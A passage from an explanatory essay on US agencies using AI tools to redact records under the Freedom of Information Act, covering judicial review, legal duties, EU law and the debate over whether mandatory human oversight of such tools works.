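Courts have more power than appeals officers but often do less checking of the text itself. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Restoring Judicial Review Under the Freedom of Information Act*, Ryan Mulvey argues that judges often decide these cases mainly from the agency's declarations, with little testing by the requester. The Department of Justice's guide to the Act cites appeals court rulings that let an agency win without a trial based on its sworn statements if they are reasonably specific, they place the text logically within an exemption, and nothing contradicts them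 or suggests bad faith.

A requester who cannot see the redacted text will struggle to dispute the agency's reasons for withholding it. AI could make this worse, because a language model can produce equally specific and logical justifications for wrong and right redactions, as ChatGPT did with the Clinton paragraphs. A judge can read the unredacted record, but few will do that for thousands of pages. Results from a blind sample would be better evidence than another declaration, and a requester's lawyer could reasonably ask whether the agency has such results.

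### What the law requires

US law sets the same duties whatever software an agency uses. The agency must make a search reasonably calculated to uncover all the relevant documents, release separable text, mark each exemption, and give reasons for what it withholds. Foster argues that "reasons" must explain enough for a reasonable requester to evaluate the claim, and notes that Congress uses the phrase "reasons therefor" in more than 300 provisions of federal law. In court, agencies often file a Vaughn index, named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, which lists what they withheld and why.

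To meet these duties with an AI tool, an agency needs to record from the start which systems it searched, which terms it used, and every redaction. It should also keep the untouched original beside the redacted copy, because blind review is impossible without it. A person should be able to trace an error to its source and correct it. An index written by the tool is useful too, but somebody still has to judge whether its reasons are right.

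Checkers also need to apply the foreseeable-harm test. A blind reviewer who checks only whether an exemption applies will count some over-redactions as correct. In 2021, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the FBI had not given specific enough reasons to expect harm from releasing some deliberative records. Baron and Wilczek think that judging harm may be too hard for today's software, though perhaps not for long.

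None of these duties requires an agency to measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes. Some reformers want to go further. Ronald Capaldi proposes algorithmic audits and a public explanation of how agencies use AI on requests, according to the Brechner FOI Project's *Study* (2025). He would also stop agencies from using the trade secrets exemption to hide procedures that contractors develop. Adam Marshall, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, would match the precautions to the task. He treats acknowledging requests and removing duplicates as low-risk, and the decisions at the core of the law as high-risk.

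The EU's AI Act mentions over-reliance, but its rules for high-risk systems probably do not cover this use. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it falls within a list of sensitive areas, such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Answering requests for government records is not on the list. A recital gives anonymising court decisions and documents as an example of supporting work in the justice system that should not count as high-risk. The Act also does not ordinarily govern US or British authorities answering requests at home.

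If the rules did apply, they might achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that suppliers will try to meet the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias with just a warning notice. They believe the law should be read as requiring measures that work, and that the organisations using a system share the responsibility because they control workload and training.

Enforcement would be difficult because a single decision rarely proves bias. A reviewer who approved one wrong redaction may have relied too much on the tool, or may have read the passage carefully and made an honest mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine records of many decisions, including time stamps that suggest inattention. Results from planted errors would be stronger evidence because they would show how often a reviewer follows wrong suggestions, though not why the reviewer made a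 particular decision.

European data protection law may require closer scrutiny of formal approval. In a case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on a machine's output, even when a person has the power to decide otherwise. That rule protects people from certain automated decisions about themselves, so it probably would not cover most redactions.

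### The dispute over mandatory human oversight

Green argues that promises of human oversight, such as agencies' assurances to the public that a person approves every suggestion, can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven ask for oversight to be "meaningful", without defining the word precisely. He concludes that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, because they follow bad advice and often make the result worse when they override an algorithm.

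If Green is right, requiring a human reviewer can make a faulty tool seem safe enough to buy and shift the blame for its errors to the reviewer. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An agency could similarly blame an analyst for a leaked name after giving that analyst one day to check 13,000 pages.

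Much of Green's evidence comes from tasks unlike redaction, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge cannot look up the answer to that, while a redaction reviewer can at least read the passage and the law. The law students checking default judgments caught most of their assistant's mistakes, so human review can be useful. But Green's point about false reassurance still applies to any agency that relies on its reviewers without knowing how many errors they catch.

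Baron and Wilczek defend greater use of AI by arguing that the current system is a "black box" too. Requesters already wait a long time for poorly explained redactions. The federal backlog grew from about 72,000 requests in 2012 to 222,000 in 2024, and the Food and Drug Administration once said it would need 55 years to process a request. The National Archives has opened less than 1% of its 634 million White House emails to the public, largely because archivists check them by hand for personal information.

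This is a strong argument against treating unaided review as the safe option, but it does not show that AI review is accurate. Baron and Wilczek accept that no current tool is good enough to use without human quality control. They predict that people will gradually stop checking every document and instead validate and audit the process as a whole. Wilczek works for MITRE, which built the FOIA Assistant, although the paper gives his own views.

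Green also wants scrutiny of the whole process, but earlier, before an agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions. The agency would have to justify the adoption in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the justification. He thinks some forms of oversight deserve testing, including asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Baron and Wilczek would leave each agency to weigh the risks itself.

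HHS would have had trouble meeting Green's standard because its pilot system had no successful record in a similar federal setting. Waiting for evidence from elsewhere would have prolonged the delays that Baron and Wilczek describe. But HHS could have collected its own evidence before using the tool on live requests. It could have run the tool on closed requests, planted errors and had other staff review a sample blind.
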